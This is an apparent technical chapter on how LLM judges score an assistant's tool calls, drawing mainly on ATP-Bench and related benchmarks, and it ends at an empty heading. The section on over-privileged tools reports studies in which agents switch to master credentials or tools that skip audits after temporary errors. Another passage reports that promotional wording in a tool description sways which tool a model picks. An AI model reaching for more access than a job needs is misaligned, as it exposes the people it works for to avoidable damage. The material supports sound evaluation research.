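A strict test is hardest to justify when the assistant uses a tool to check its work. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a model writes, "I need to use code to ensure the accuracy of my calculation," and then runs a program to work out 30 × 40 ÷ 2. They list this as an error, which seems fair for such a simple calculation. The savings figure takes more steps, so a mistake is more likely, but GPT-5 Nano's instructions rule out double-checking of any kind.

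A check that finds no mistake looks unnecessary afterwards, but the assistant has to decide before it knows the result. What matters at that point is how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Zeng and colleagues give a rule that takes both into account. In simplified form, a call is worth making if

chance of a correct answer with the tool − chance without it > extra cost of the call ÷ value of a correct answer

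Suppose the assistant gets the savings figure right 95% of the time without the tool and 99% with it, a gain of 0.04. If a call costs 1p and a correct answer is worth 10p to the user, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the call is not worth making. If the user is about to make a decision that makes a correct answer worth £10, the right-hand side is 0.001 and the call is clearly worth making. Under Yang and colleagues' prompt, the call counts as unneeded in both cases, because a competent model could have answered without help.

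A strict test suits a developer who wants to control costs, for instance in a service that answers millions of casual questions and pays for each search. A looser test suits a developer who needs reliable answers, for instance in an assistant that calculates tax payments. Yang and colleagues had good reason to be strict, since they wanted to stop an agent from running searches that didn't help with its task.

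But a loose test should not excuse every check. The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that tools can lower accuracy on easy problems, so a developer should not assume that an extra call is harmless. Under the rule, if the tool makes a correct answer less likely, the left-hand side is negative and even a free call is not worth making.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a new question. A developer could instead have the judge sort calls into those the answer depends on, those that check an answer the assistant could have produced alone, and those that do neither. The developer could then decide whether checks count as necessary for each kind of task. With a single true-or-false verdict, the judge would mark both a sensible check of a tax calculation and a pointless web search as unnecessary.

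## Judging whether the right tool was chosen

After finding that a picture would help, the judge checks whether the assistant called a suitable tool. In ATP-Bench, the judge compares the call with the tool's capability boundary, a written statement of which jobs the tool is for. A call outside the boundary fails outright.

### Five tools and their boundaries

| Tool | Job | Parameters | Invented example of a call outside the boundary |
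|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reuse a picture from the documents, such as a recipe step, a complex diagram or a product detail | `img_index`: the picture's label | Showing the user's photo of a bare wall to illustrate how it would look with tiles |
| Search | Find a picture of something real, such as a landmark, an artwork, a celebrity or a map | `query`: the search words | Searching the web for the user's own face with shorter hair |
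| Diffusion | Generate a picture of a creative idea, a design draft or an abstract concept | `prompt`: a description of the picture | Generating a bar chart of monthly rainfall |
| Edit | Change a supplied picture, for example by circling a part or previewing a hairstyle | `img_index` and `prompt`: the picture's label and the change | Drawing an engine when nobody has supplied a picture of one |
| Code | Draw charts from data, or technical drawings | `type` and `data`: the kind of diagram and a description of the data | Producing a portrait of Mozart |

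Some of these limits are technical. An image generator can draw a convincing bar chart, but the bars may not match the data. A plotting program draws them to scale.

Other limits set a preference between tools that could both do the work. A search engine can find photographs of painted nails, but Liu and colleagues assign nail art to the reference tool because search engines perform poorly on such specific pictures. Similarly, the assistant should generate a picture of an outfit only if it has no reference picture. The judge needs information about which pictures the assistant had, as well as what an image generator can do, to assess that call.

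### Compliance with a written rule

The assistant works from the same boundaries, which Liu and colleagues put in both the prompt for the models under test and the prompt that produced the reference answers. The tool-choice check therefore measures how well a model follows a specification in its prompt, not whether it could identify the best tool without one.

This is fair to the assistant, which doesn't lose marks for breaking a rule it never saw. But a mistake in the rule can lead to wrong verdicts. If a developer listed maps under diffusion by mistake, an assistant that generated an invented street map would pass, and one that searched for a real map would fail.

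Boundaries also go out of date. If a new image generator could draw accurate charts, the developer would need to change both the assistant's prompt and the judge's. If only one changed, the judge would fail calls that followed the assistant's instructions.

### When two tools fit

Liu and colleagues use the example "La Tour Eiffel in rain" to illustrate the overlap between image search and diffusion. Suppose an answer about visiting Paris in November needs this picture. The assistant could search for a photograph, since search is the tool for landmarks. It could also generate the image, since diffusion is the tool for creative images and the picture has to combine a particular place with particular weather.

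The user's purpose can sometimes determine which tool is right. A traveller who wants to know what the view is like in bad weather needs a real photograph, while a student designing a poster might prefer a generated picture. If the answer only needs an attractive illustration, either tool is defensible.

Diagrams cause a similar problem. The assistant's instructions list diagrams under diffusion, flowcharts under reference and technical drawings under code. If the documents contain no flowchart of how to make bread, the assistant could reasonably draw one with either the image generator or the code tool.

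To find out how models handle the overlap between search and diffusion, Liu and colleagues reworded the boundaries without changing the tools. They compared the original wording with one version that favoured search and another that favoured diffusion. They measured how often each model used each tool on a sample of 800 questions, 100 from each category.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shifted towards search under the first new wording and strongly towards diffusion under the second. GPT-5 remained conservative under all three wordings. In the main test, too, it rarely used any tool except reference, so it had few calls to redirect.

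Liu and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a developer can redirect an assistant by editing its prompt when the tools change. It also complicates grading, because a model's mix of tools partly reflects the prompt. If a model searches for the Eiffel Tower under one wording and generates it under another, its skill at choosing tools has not changed.

The wording of a tool's description can sway a model's choice even when it adds nothing about what the tool does. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to one description, calling that tool the most effective for the purpose and recommending its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the praised tool correctly in 78.3% of tests and the other in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. They tested every pair in both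 orders because both models otherwise favoured whichever tool came first.

Both models are now old, and Faghih and colleagues tested them as assistants, not as judges. Still, a judge is also a language model, so a developer who copies a supplier's tool descriptions into the judge's prompt risks passing on the supplier's advertising. It is safer to describe what the tool does and leave out the praise.

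### Judging against a vague boundary

If the boundary between two tools is vague, a judge that must pass or fail the call has to decide for itself where the boundary lies. Two judges could then disagree about a generated image of the Eiffel Tower without either having misread the boundary.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases like this, in which more than one rating is reasonable. It compares collecting ratings by forced choice, where the rater picks one answer, with collecting response sets, where the rater picks every answer that seems reasonable.

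Suppose three people think the generated Eiffel Tower could reasonably pass or fail. If each has to choose one answer, all three might choose "pass", which would look like firm agreement. A judge that chose "fail" would then appear wrong, although all three considered that verdict reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual way to pick a judge is to compare its single answers with a single human label. The judge picked this way performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The effect may be larger or smaller for tool choice, but forcing a single verdict when the rule is unclear creates the same problem there.

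A developer can remove some of the ambiguity with an extra rule, such as that pictures of real places come from search unless the user wants an imagined scene. For cases that are still ambiguous, the judge could have a third verdict, "either tool would do", which counts as a pass. Without it, an assistant's score depends partly on whether it happens to interpret the boundary between the tools as the judge does.

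### Pass rates near the ceiling

The share of calls that passed the tool-choice check, meaning they broke no boundary, ranged from 80.22% for LLaMA-3.2-11B to 98.33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The check is much less useful for comparing strong models. Five of them scored between 96.44% and 98.33%, although their Success Rates ranged from 69.37% to 80.81%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest Success Rate but came fourth on tool choice.

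When nearly every call passes, a few mistakes by the judge can change how the models rank. GPT-5 had the lowest pass rate of the five, at 96.44%. If the judge had wrongly failed two in every hundred of GPT-5's calls, its true rate would be 98.44%, slightly above the rate recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such mistakes are more likely when the tools' uses overlap, because a model may tend to generate pictures where the judge favors searching for them.

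The rates are probably so high because most choices are easy. Models rely heavily on the reference tool, and reusing a picture from the documents seldom breaks a boundary. Among the other four tools, models used diffusion most and code least, so the average includes few of the harder choices.

A developer would learn more from separate results for each tool. When Liu and colleagues broke down the Success Rate by tool, Qwen3-VL-Plus did well with diffusion and search but much worse with code and edit. A developer could also add questions for which the most obvious tool is wrong.

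### Tools with more access than the job needs

The tools in ATP-Bench only find, make or change pictures, so a bad choice usually does the reader little harm. An agent's tools, however, may be able to delete records or read private files. A tool that can do the job may then still be a bad choice because it has more access than the job needs.

Suppose a company asks an agent to record an employee's new manager. One tool makes the change through the personnel system, which notifies the people involved and keeps a log. Another writes directly to the database, skipping the usual checks. A third uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. All three can record the new manager, but a mistake with the third could do far more damage.

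This scenario comes from ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it alone. Three have lower privilege (less access or authority) and three have higher privilege. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work. The agent has five turns.

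A choice is over-privileged if a less powerful tool could still do the job. Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if U contains a tool t with

p(t) < p(h)

In the benchmark's scoring, any lower-privilege tool that the agent has not tried counts as still available.

To make sure that all six tools could do the job, Yang, Bu and colleagues had two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, rate each tool as fully, partly or not at all sufficient, and then had people check the results. They told the human reviewers to accept any tool that achieved the user's goal, even if it bypassed audits or safety checks. Every tool in the finished benchmark passed this test, so a judge that considered only capability would approve every choice an agent could make there, including the master credentials.

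Of the eleven models tested, six made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made such choices more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

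Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily lower its over-privilege rate. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85.8% of requests in a test of harmful tasks, up from 21.6%, but its over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Newer models have the same problem even when no errors provoke it. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing from 20 skills, which are written guides to a kind of task and the tools it involves. The correct answer was the least powerful skill that could handle the request. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, mostly because the models chose a skill with more privilege than the request needed.

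In a second test, Li and colleagues assigned the skill and had the models choose the tools. Between 43.8% and 61.2% of the answers counted as over-privileged, meaning they included at least one tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even if that tool was harmless.

An agent may choose too powerful a tool because nobody has told it how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added this information to the tool descriptions in ToolPrivBench. For example, they labelled the personnel-system tool "write, cost 3/10" and the master-credentials tool "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the over-privilege rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Adding an irrelevant figure, the tool's typical response time, did not lower the rate for any of the eight models.

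Much of this improvement came from Qwen3.5-397B only delaying its use of powerful tools. It often tried each of the three lower-privilege tools once, got three errors and then used a powerful one. The benchmark does not count that as over-privileged, although repeating any of the first three calls would have worked. The share of tasks the model completed without any higher-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. It reached 51.1% when Parkinson and colleagues also instructed the model to use the minimum permissions and retry at the same level.

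A model can also have a low over-privilege rate while leaving many tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.5% without labels or the extra instruction, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. In most tasks, it tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

A judge could check privilege much as it checks capability boundaries. It would need a privilege label for every available tool, including those the agent did not call, and a record of which calls failed and why. It could then fail an agent that used the master credentials after a temporary error, and pass one that used them because no other tool could do the job.

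The labels would need clear definitions too. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model draft theirs and an independent person relabel 150 of the tools. The person and the model agreed on whether a tool could read, write or administer for 82% of those 150, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce). In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the person chose "administer" for a tool the model had labelled "write". A judge that relied on the model's labels could therefore treat some administrator tools as ordinary ones.

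## Judging whether a call sits at the right point

A useful picture from a suitable tool can still appear far from the step it explains, or in the middle of a sentence. The Precision Inspector scores these faults separately from 0 to 2, the first under semantic position and the second under structural integrity.

### One call in three places

Liu and colleagues include the placement rules in the prompt for the models under test. A tag belongs immediately after the paragraph it illustrates. It must not interrupt a sentence, separate closely linked clauses or appear before the point is complete. The model also may not announce the picture with a phrase such as "Here is a diagram". The reference answers follow much the same rules, and when annotators found a misplaced tag in one, they moved it to a paragraph boundary.

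Suppose the bread recipe contains this passage, and the assistant could put its call for the photograph of the crossing strands at A, B or C:

> Pinch the four strands together at the top. Take the strand on the far right and pass it over the next one, (A) under the one after that and over the last. Repeat until you reach the ends.
>
> (B)
>
> Cover the loaf and leave it to rise for an hour.
>
> Brush it with beaten egg and bake it for 30 minutes.
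>
> (C)

| Place | Semantic position | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A, inside the sentence | 2 | 1 or 0 |
| B, after the paragraph on plaiting | 2 | 2 |
| C, after the baking instructions | 0 | 2 |

With the call at C, the reader bakes the loaf before seeing how to plait it. If the call came one paragraph earlier, after the rising, a judge would probably consider it slightly late and give it a 1.

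The structural mark for A is harder to settle. The call splits a sentence, which fits the wording for 1 (a forced split). But the assistant's instructions strictly prohibit this, which suggests 0 (severe disruption). The choice may decide whether the call passes, since Liu and colleagues do not say whether a 1 is enough to pass. The scale also has no mark for a call that comes slightly too early, such as a photograph placed above the paragraph on plaiting.

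### Why nearly every call passes

For nine of the ten models, more than 95% of calls passed the check for semantic position. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-11B, at 79.24%. Pass rates for structural integrity ranged from 88.09% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 99.98% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The two weakest results come from different faults. Qwen2.5-VL-72B usually put its calls near the right text (97.25%) but more often broke up the layout. LLaMA-3.2-11B did better on layout (93.02%) than on position, perhaps partly because so many of its pictures were decorative and had no particular text to go with. A combined score like the one in *LLM-I*, which covers placement, tool choice and parameters, would hide this difference.

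The high rates could mean that models place calls well or that the judge overlooks bad placement. If the judge never fails a well-placed call, then

pass rate = 1 − (share of calls misplaced × share of misplaced calls the judge notices)

A model scores 98% on placement if it misplaces 2% of its calls and the judge flags all of those, but also if it misplaces 10% and the judge flags only a fifth of them.

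Models may really be good at placing calls. The rule is simple, and a model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it can easily add a tag about plaiting right after the paragraph on plaiting. In the Lake Suwa response, each of the four tags directly follows a paragraph that mentions its subject, so their full marks on both checks seem deserved.

How the judge treats wrong pictures also raises the position rates. Liu and colleagues found that mid-tier models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B often referred to pictures unrelated to the surrounding text. Yet nearly all of that model's calls passed on semantic position, while only 59.27% passed on parameters. The judge apparently scores position as if the model had shown the picture it meant to show, and counts the wrong label as a parameter fault. This separates the two faults, but it means a high position rate doesn't guarantee that readers see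 relevant pictures beside the text.

Some evidence from another benchmark suggests that judges are lenient. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Text-and-Image Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses requests that specify a layout, such as four pictures with a short text after each. A language model works out the required sequence of text and pictures from the request, and the answer passes only if its sequence matches exactly. Answers planned by Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 32.3% of the time, and those from the researchers' own agent passed 87.1% of the time.

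An LLM judge, GPT-4o, also gave each answer an overall score. Although it had the request and a good reference answer, it scored the two systems almost equally, at 6.25 and 6.26. Answers prepared by people averaged 9.27. Chen and colleagues concluded that such a judge assesses structure poorly, including the number of pictures, and that attractive pictures sway its scores. The Precision Inspector's task is easier because it scores layout separately and doesn't see the finished pictures. It also uses a newer judge model.

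A developer could test how much a judge overlooks by taking responses whose tags people agree are well placed and making altered copies of each. The developer could move a tag down a paragraph in one copy, to the end of the answer in another, and inside a sentence in a third, or swap two tags. If the judge is sensitive to position, the semantic mark should fall for the delayed and swapped tags, and the structural mark for the tag inside a sentence. The judge should also mark the original responses, because a judge that failed everything would catch every moved tag. Mohammadi's customer-support test also planted known faults beside fault-free runs.

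A short program can do much of the structural check without a language model, by testing whether the text before a tag ends with a full stop and whether the tag stands between paragraphs. It would make some mistakes with headings and lists, but it could check every response in the benchmark and flag the judge's marks that look doubtful.

### Comparing the order with a reference answer

Other benchmarks score position by comparing the response with a reference answer. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-IGBench*, models choose from supplied pictures, so a program can compare the two lists of pictures directly. One measure is based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other:

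score = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer list

A second measure, the Kendall score, is the share of picture pairs in the right order, counting only pictures that appear in both lists. Suppose the reference shows the dough, the crossing strands and the baked loaf, while the response shows the dough, the loaf and the strands. Two substitutions would correct the list, so the first score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the Kendall score is about 0.67.

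An assistant that put all three pictures at the end of the recipe in the right order would still get full marks on both measures, so Zhang and colleagues add an Alignment Score to check position. For each picture that appears in both the response and the reference, a model that measures similarity of meaning compares the surrounding text in the two. Pictures grouped at the end would score badly because the text around them would be about baking.

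Zhang and colleagues tested these measures against human ratings of 200 answers. They describe the correlation as high, but for the fit between pictures and text it was only 0.172, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers the Alignment Score together with an automatic measure of how well each picture matches its text. A GPT-4o judge had a slightly lower correlation, 0.151. Neither result gives much reason to trust a score for a single answer.

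*MRAMG-Bench* (2025) uses both a reference and a judge. Its ordering score is based on the weighted edit distance from a reference list of pictures, and it applies only to recipes and instruction manuals, where answers often need several pictures in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, with 54.62 out of 100. The researchers attribute the low scores to models' poor grasp of picture order. But missing and wrong pictures also lower the score, and only 62.23% of the pictures Gemini inserted were correct, so we can't tell from the ordering score alone how many correct pictures were out of order.

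The position score in *MRAMG-Bench*, which comes from a GPT-4o judge, has a similar problem. When seven models answered web questions using text descriptions of the pictures, each model's position score was within 2.5 points of its percentage of correct pictures. The judge may have given wrong pictures low position scores because they didn't belong anywhere in the answer. Whatever the cause, the position score adds little information beyond the share of correct pictures.

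Later studies have kept the ordering score and added other measures. *M2IO-R1* (2025) also scores each position in the answer using a reference and averages the scores. *VIG-RL* (2026) combines position, the correctness of the text and the relevance of the pictures in an overall score.

These measures compare an answer with a single reference, so they can penalise a good alternative, such as a list of sights in Kyoto that starts with a different temple.

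### Testing a position by the words that follow

An older method, from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), judges a call's position by whether the call helps a model predict the text that follows. It uses neither a reference answer nor a prompted judge. Schick and colleagues wanted to train GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. To get examples of well-placed calls, they had GPT-J add calls to ordinary web text and kept the ones that improved its predictions.

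At each point in a text, GPT-J gives a probability that a tool call would start there. The researchers kept the most likely points, had GPT-J write several possible calls at each, and ran them all. They then measured the model's loss on the text after the call. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better prediction. For a call at point i,

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ × log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

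Here xⱼ is the token at point j (a token is a word or part of a word), n is the length of the text, p is the probability GPT-J gives to that token, and z is any extra information the model receives first. The weights w determine how much each token counts. The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. Taking the lower value prevents a call from getting credit just because its question reveals the next words. The threshold τ sets how far L⁺ must fall below L⁻.

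Because of the weights, the score depends on the call's position as well as its usefulness. The weights fall in equal steps from the first token after the call to zero at the sixth, so only five tokens count, and the first carries a third of the total weight. In one example, a call that looks up the length of the Nile comes just before "6,853 kilometers" and scores 2.08. The same call would probably have scored much lower at the start of the sentence, because knowing the river's length does little to help predict the words "The Nile has an approximate".

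The filter can keep irrelevant calls and discard useful ones. For a web page containing the phrase "Catch this fast train to success!", GPT-J searched for "Fast train success". The search returned an irrelevant passage about a 1971 pop single, but still lowered the loss by 0.92. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", which Schick and colleagues considered useful, lowered it by only 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have kept the search and discarded the calendar call.

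The right position for a call depends on whether the model or the reader uses the result. ATP-Bench's rules forbid the Nile call because it interrupts a sentence. But GPT-J needs the number before it can write the next word, and the software can hide the call from the reader. A picture is for the reader, who can finish the paragraph before seeing it.

### Calls made too early

An agent also needs some results before it can continue, so the judge has to decide whether the agent made the call at the right time. This is the first of ten questions in the checklist from *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's judge, Qwen3-max, reads the context, the tool's description, the input and the response, then answers each question with 1 for yes or 0 for no and a short explanation.

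| Part of the call | Questions for the judge |
|---|---|
| Use | Should the agent call the tool now? If so, is this tool appropriate? |
| Input | Are all the required inputs there? Does the tool support them? Are they in the right format? Do they match the context? |
| Response | Is it useful? Does it fit the tool's purpose? Is it correct for the input? Does it help with the task? |

To decide whether a call comes at the right point, the judge must check whether the agent has all the information the call needs and whether the environment is ready. In a conversation with several turns, it must also check which tools depend on others.

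Suppose a user wants ideas for dinner on Friday, and the agent immediately calls a restaurant-booking tool. The tool can book a table, but the call comes too early because nobody has chosen a restaurant. Wang and colleagues found this mistake in their agent's records, where only 38.89% of calls to the booking tool had succeeded. In another case, the agent called a program that counts the lines in a file before finding out which folder the file was in, and got an error.

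Wang and colleagues use the verdicts to write advice for the agent. Their system, ExpG, groups past calls to a tool by their pattern of ten answers, so that calls with the same faults go together. Qwen3-max then summarises a selection of these calls in at most 200 words, and the agent reads the summary the next time it has access to the tool. The advice for the booking tool is to book only when the user clearly wants to reserve a table, and otherwise to look for restaurants first. The advice for the line counter is to find the file before counting its lines.

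Across three benchmarks, this advice raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 74.41% to 81.82%, above the 78.49% that the much larger Qwen3-235B reached without advice. On BFCL-V3, the benchmark with the longest tasks, success fell from 66.96% to 62.18% when the weaker Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-max as the judge. Wang and colleagues checked the records for some of the tools by hand and considered over 95% of those records reliable.

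None of these figures measures timing alone. The closest is the MetaTool result, from a benchmark in which the agent names a tool but does not run it. There the judge assessed only timing and tool choice, and gave full marks for everything else. Qwen3-8B improved from 76.97% to 84.88%, but the largest gains came when it had to choose between similar tools, so better timing may have contributed little.

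The judge also reads the tool's response before answering the timing question, while the agent had to make the call without seeing it. An error in the response can therefore make a reasonable call look premature. Wang and colleagues describe a timer-cancelling tool with instructions in its description to enter a device's ID number as its name. The tool rejected the number, and the judge attributed the error to the agent for entering the wrong name, although the description was at fault. A developer could reduce this risk by having the judge answer the timing question before it sees the response.

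A late call may be harder for this judge to notice than an early one. Suppose an agent pays a refund and then checks whether the customer was entitled to it. The check has all the information it needs, so the judge could reasonably answer that the agent should make it now, even though the agent should have made it before paying. When the developer knows that one call must come before another, a program can check the order exactly, using a dependency graph like the one in *AgentJudgeBench*. When there is no written rule, the judge must also decide whether the agent should have made the call earlier.

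## From marks on single calls to a score for the response

The Precision Inspector gives a developer up to six verdicts on each call, but comparing two assistants is easier with one figure for each. In ATP-Bench this is the Success Rate:

Success Rate = calls that pass every check ÷ all calls made

Suppose a longer version of the bread recipe contains four calls.

| Call | Failed checks | Successful? |
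|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the crossing strands | None | Yes |
| Photograph of the tucked-in ends, with the wrong label | Parameters | No |
| Photograph of the baked loaf | None | Yes |
| Generated picture of a cosy kitchen | Necessity | No |

Two of the four calls succeed, so the Success Rate is 50%. The assistant passed 22 of the 24 separate checks, so averaging over checks would give 92%. The Success Rate is closer to what the reader gets, which is two useful pictures out of four. However, it counts a call with one small fault the same as a call that fails every check.

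### How one weak check lowers the total

A model's Success Rate can't be higher than its pass rate on its weakest check. Pass rates on the parameter check ranged from 59.27%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to 90.27%. Even if all of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calls had passed the other five checks, about four in ten would have failed overall.

Format rates ranged from 27.95% for InternVL3.5-14B to 100%. Because a call had to pass the format check to succeed, at most 27.95% of InternVL3.5-14B's calls could do so, and its Success Rate averaged 10.12%.

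Repairing a weak check can therefore raise the total greatly. Liu and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt and retested three models on 800 questions. The Success Rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 39.06% to 72.88%, which they attributed to more accurate calls and better formatting. GPT-4o rose from 63.05% to 82.01%, while LLaMA-3.2-11B rose only from 25.35% to 26.62%.

Occasional failures on each check can also lower the Success Rate substantially. If a model passed each of the six checks 95% of the time, and failures on different checks were independent, its Success Rate would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

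In practice, the failures are not independent. Multiplying the six pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about 66.8%, but its reported Success Rate in the same breakdown is 74.09%, so its failures must cluster on the same calls, leaving more calls free of faults. Similarly, if the wrong label in the bread recipe had been on the kitchen picture, three of the four calls would have succeeded instead of two, with the same pass rate on every check. Because the six pass rates alone do not determine the Success Rate, a developer needs the record for each call.

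This comparison assumes that each percentage is a share of calls, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how marks from 0 to 2 become percentages. A judge might mark the parameters of 100 calls and give 80 of them a 2, ten a 1 and ten a 0. The pass rate would be 80% if only a 2 passes and 90% if a 1 is enough. If the percentage is instead the average mark as a share of the maximum, it would be 85%. The definition of a successful call requires "the correct parameters", which suggests that only a 2 passes but doesn't confirm it.

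### What to do when there are no calls

An assistant can get a Success Rate of 100% by making one safe call. If the bread recipe contained only the photograph of the crossing strands, its score would double. But the reader would lose the picture of the baked loaf and still not see how to tuck in the ends.

An assistant that makes no calls has no Success Rate, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Researchers handle this case in different ways. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with a calculator, divides by one when there are no calls, so the assistant's precision is 0. That is fair if the task needed a calculator, but an assistant that rightly made no calls also gets 0 for both precision and recall.

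*BADGER* (2026), a way of testing agents on business data, leaves such cases out. Its score for excess calls is

excess score = 1 − unmatched calls ÷ all calls made

where an unmatched call is one with no counterpart in the expected list. The score applies only if the task requires tools and the agent used some. An agent that skips a required tool is therefore exempt from this measure, and a separate recall measure has to catch the omission.

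ATP-Bench doesn't define Success Rate for a response with no calls. LLaMA-3.2-11B, which most often made no calls in a response, has a Success Rate of 0.00% on questions about academic papers. Perhaps every call it made there failed, or it made none and the program recorded a zero.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using two sets of tasks. It measures how often the model fails to call a tool on 750 tasks that need one, and how often it calls a tool anyway on another 250 that need none. A model that never calls a tool gets the best possible score on the second measure (0%) but the worst on the first (100%).

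### Looking for calls that should be there

In ATP-Bench, the Recall Inspector searches the response for missed calls. It uses six conditions, one about the wording of the text and one for each tool.

| Sign of a missed call | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The text refers to a picture that isn't there | "As the photo shows, the dough should be smooth," with no photo |
| A long description replaces a picture that the reference tool could show | Four paragraphs on plaiting without any of the user's photographs |
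| The text describes something real without a search for a picture of it | A description of a temple in Kyoto in words only |
| The user needs a creative picture, but there is no diffusion call | A design for a birthday cake in words only |
| The user needs a change to a supplied picture, but there is no edit call | Advice about a shorter haircut for a user who uploaded a portrait |
| The user needs a plot, but there is no code call | A paragraph listing twelve months of rainfall |

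The judge can easily verify that the photo of the dough is missing because the sentence refers to it. The cake, haircut and rainfall examples involve what Liu and colleagues call an implicit need, so the judge has to infer what the user would have wanted. A strict judge might accept the haircut advice without a preview, while a generous one might want a picture of every style mentioned.

*TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests agents that hold online medical consultations, restricts this kind of inference. Its judge must cite a particular message or call in the record as evidence before reporting a missed call, and may not deduct points just because a call would have been better. The judge then labels the agent's use of the tool as reasonable, minor or unreasonable. Under a similar rule, the Recall Inspector would have to quote the request for a haircut and name the uploaded portrait. Its reports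 would be easier to check, but it would probably find fewer of the missed pictures that nobody had asked for.

ATP-Bench reports the results as Missed Images, the average number of missed calls per response. Because this is a count and not a share, it tends to be higher for questions that need many pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed an average of 2.93 pictures on travel questions and 1.78 on home renovation questions, while the reference answers contain an average of 8.00 and 4.79 calls per question. Relative to those numbers, the model missed about 37% in both categories, although the raw counts make travel look much harder. The adjustment is rough because the Recall Inspector does not use the reference answers.

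A failed call doesn't necessarily count as a missed one. In the Lake Suwa response, the call with the wrong picture label would have left the reader without a view of the lake, yet the Recall Inspector reported no missed calls. Apparently it doesn't count a call as missed if the assistant attempted it. This keeps the two inspectors from penalising the same mistake twice, but Missed Images can then be lower than the number of pictures the reader lacks.

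### The Chief Judge's five bands

The Chief Judge reads both inspectors' reports and gives the response a mark from 0 to 100, which ATP-Bench calls the Final Score. Rather than combining the reports with a formula, the judge has to match the response to one of five descriptions, each with its own band of marks, and then choose a number within that band.

| Mark | Band | Description |
|---|---|---|
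| 80–100 | Excellent | All calls necessary and within their tools' boundaries, precise syntax, no missed calls |
| 60–80 | Good but flawed | Minor faults in the calls, or at most one minor missed call |
| 40–60 | Mediocre | Several parameter errors, forced splits in the text, or one or two missed calls |
| 20–40 | Poor | Severe repetition, calls outside a tool's boundary, or two or three missed calls |
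| 0–20 | Fatal | Severely broken formatting, or no attempt at the picture the user mainly wanted |

The allowances for missed calls overlap. A response with one missed call fits both "good but flawed" and "mediocre", so its mark could be anywhere from 40 to 80. The word "minor" somewhat helps the judge choose between them. With two missed calls the range is 20 to 60, and the descriptions contain no rule for when such a response is mediocre and when it is poor. The bands also share their end points, so the Lake Suwa response's 80 is both the highest mark for a flawed response and the lowest for an excellent one.

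The bands also don't adjust for the length of the response. Leaving out one picture matters more in a recipe that needs two than in a travel plan that needs eight. The Chief Judge may adjust for this somewhat on its own. On travel questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed an average of nearly three pictures per response, which fits the "poor" band, but its Final Score averaged 54.56, well inside "mediocre". This mismatch could also arise because a few responses with many missed pictures raised the average count.

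The results for InternVL3.5-14B are harder to reconcile with the bands. On encyclopedia questions, only 8.77% of its calls succeeded, and most of the failures came from broken tags. Severely broken formatting is supposed to be fatal, but the model's average Final Score on those questions was 65.37, which counts as good but flawed. The Recall Inspector found only 0.34 missed pictures per response, and the Chief Judge seems to have given that report more weight than the broken tags. A reader who received mostly text would probably weigh the tags more heavily.

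The width of the scale may itself be a problem. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people and models mark the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale. Everyone could use fractions on all three scales, so the advantage did not come from having fewer marks to choose from. The judges were marking qualities such as helpfulness, so the result may not apply to tool calls.

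### Comparing models on more than one measure

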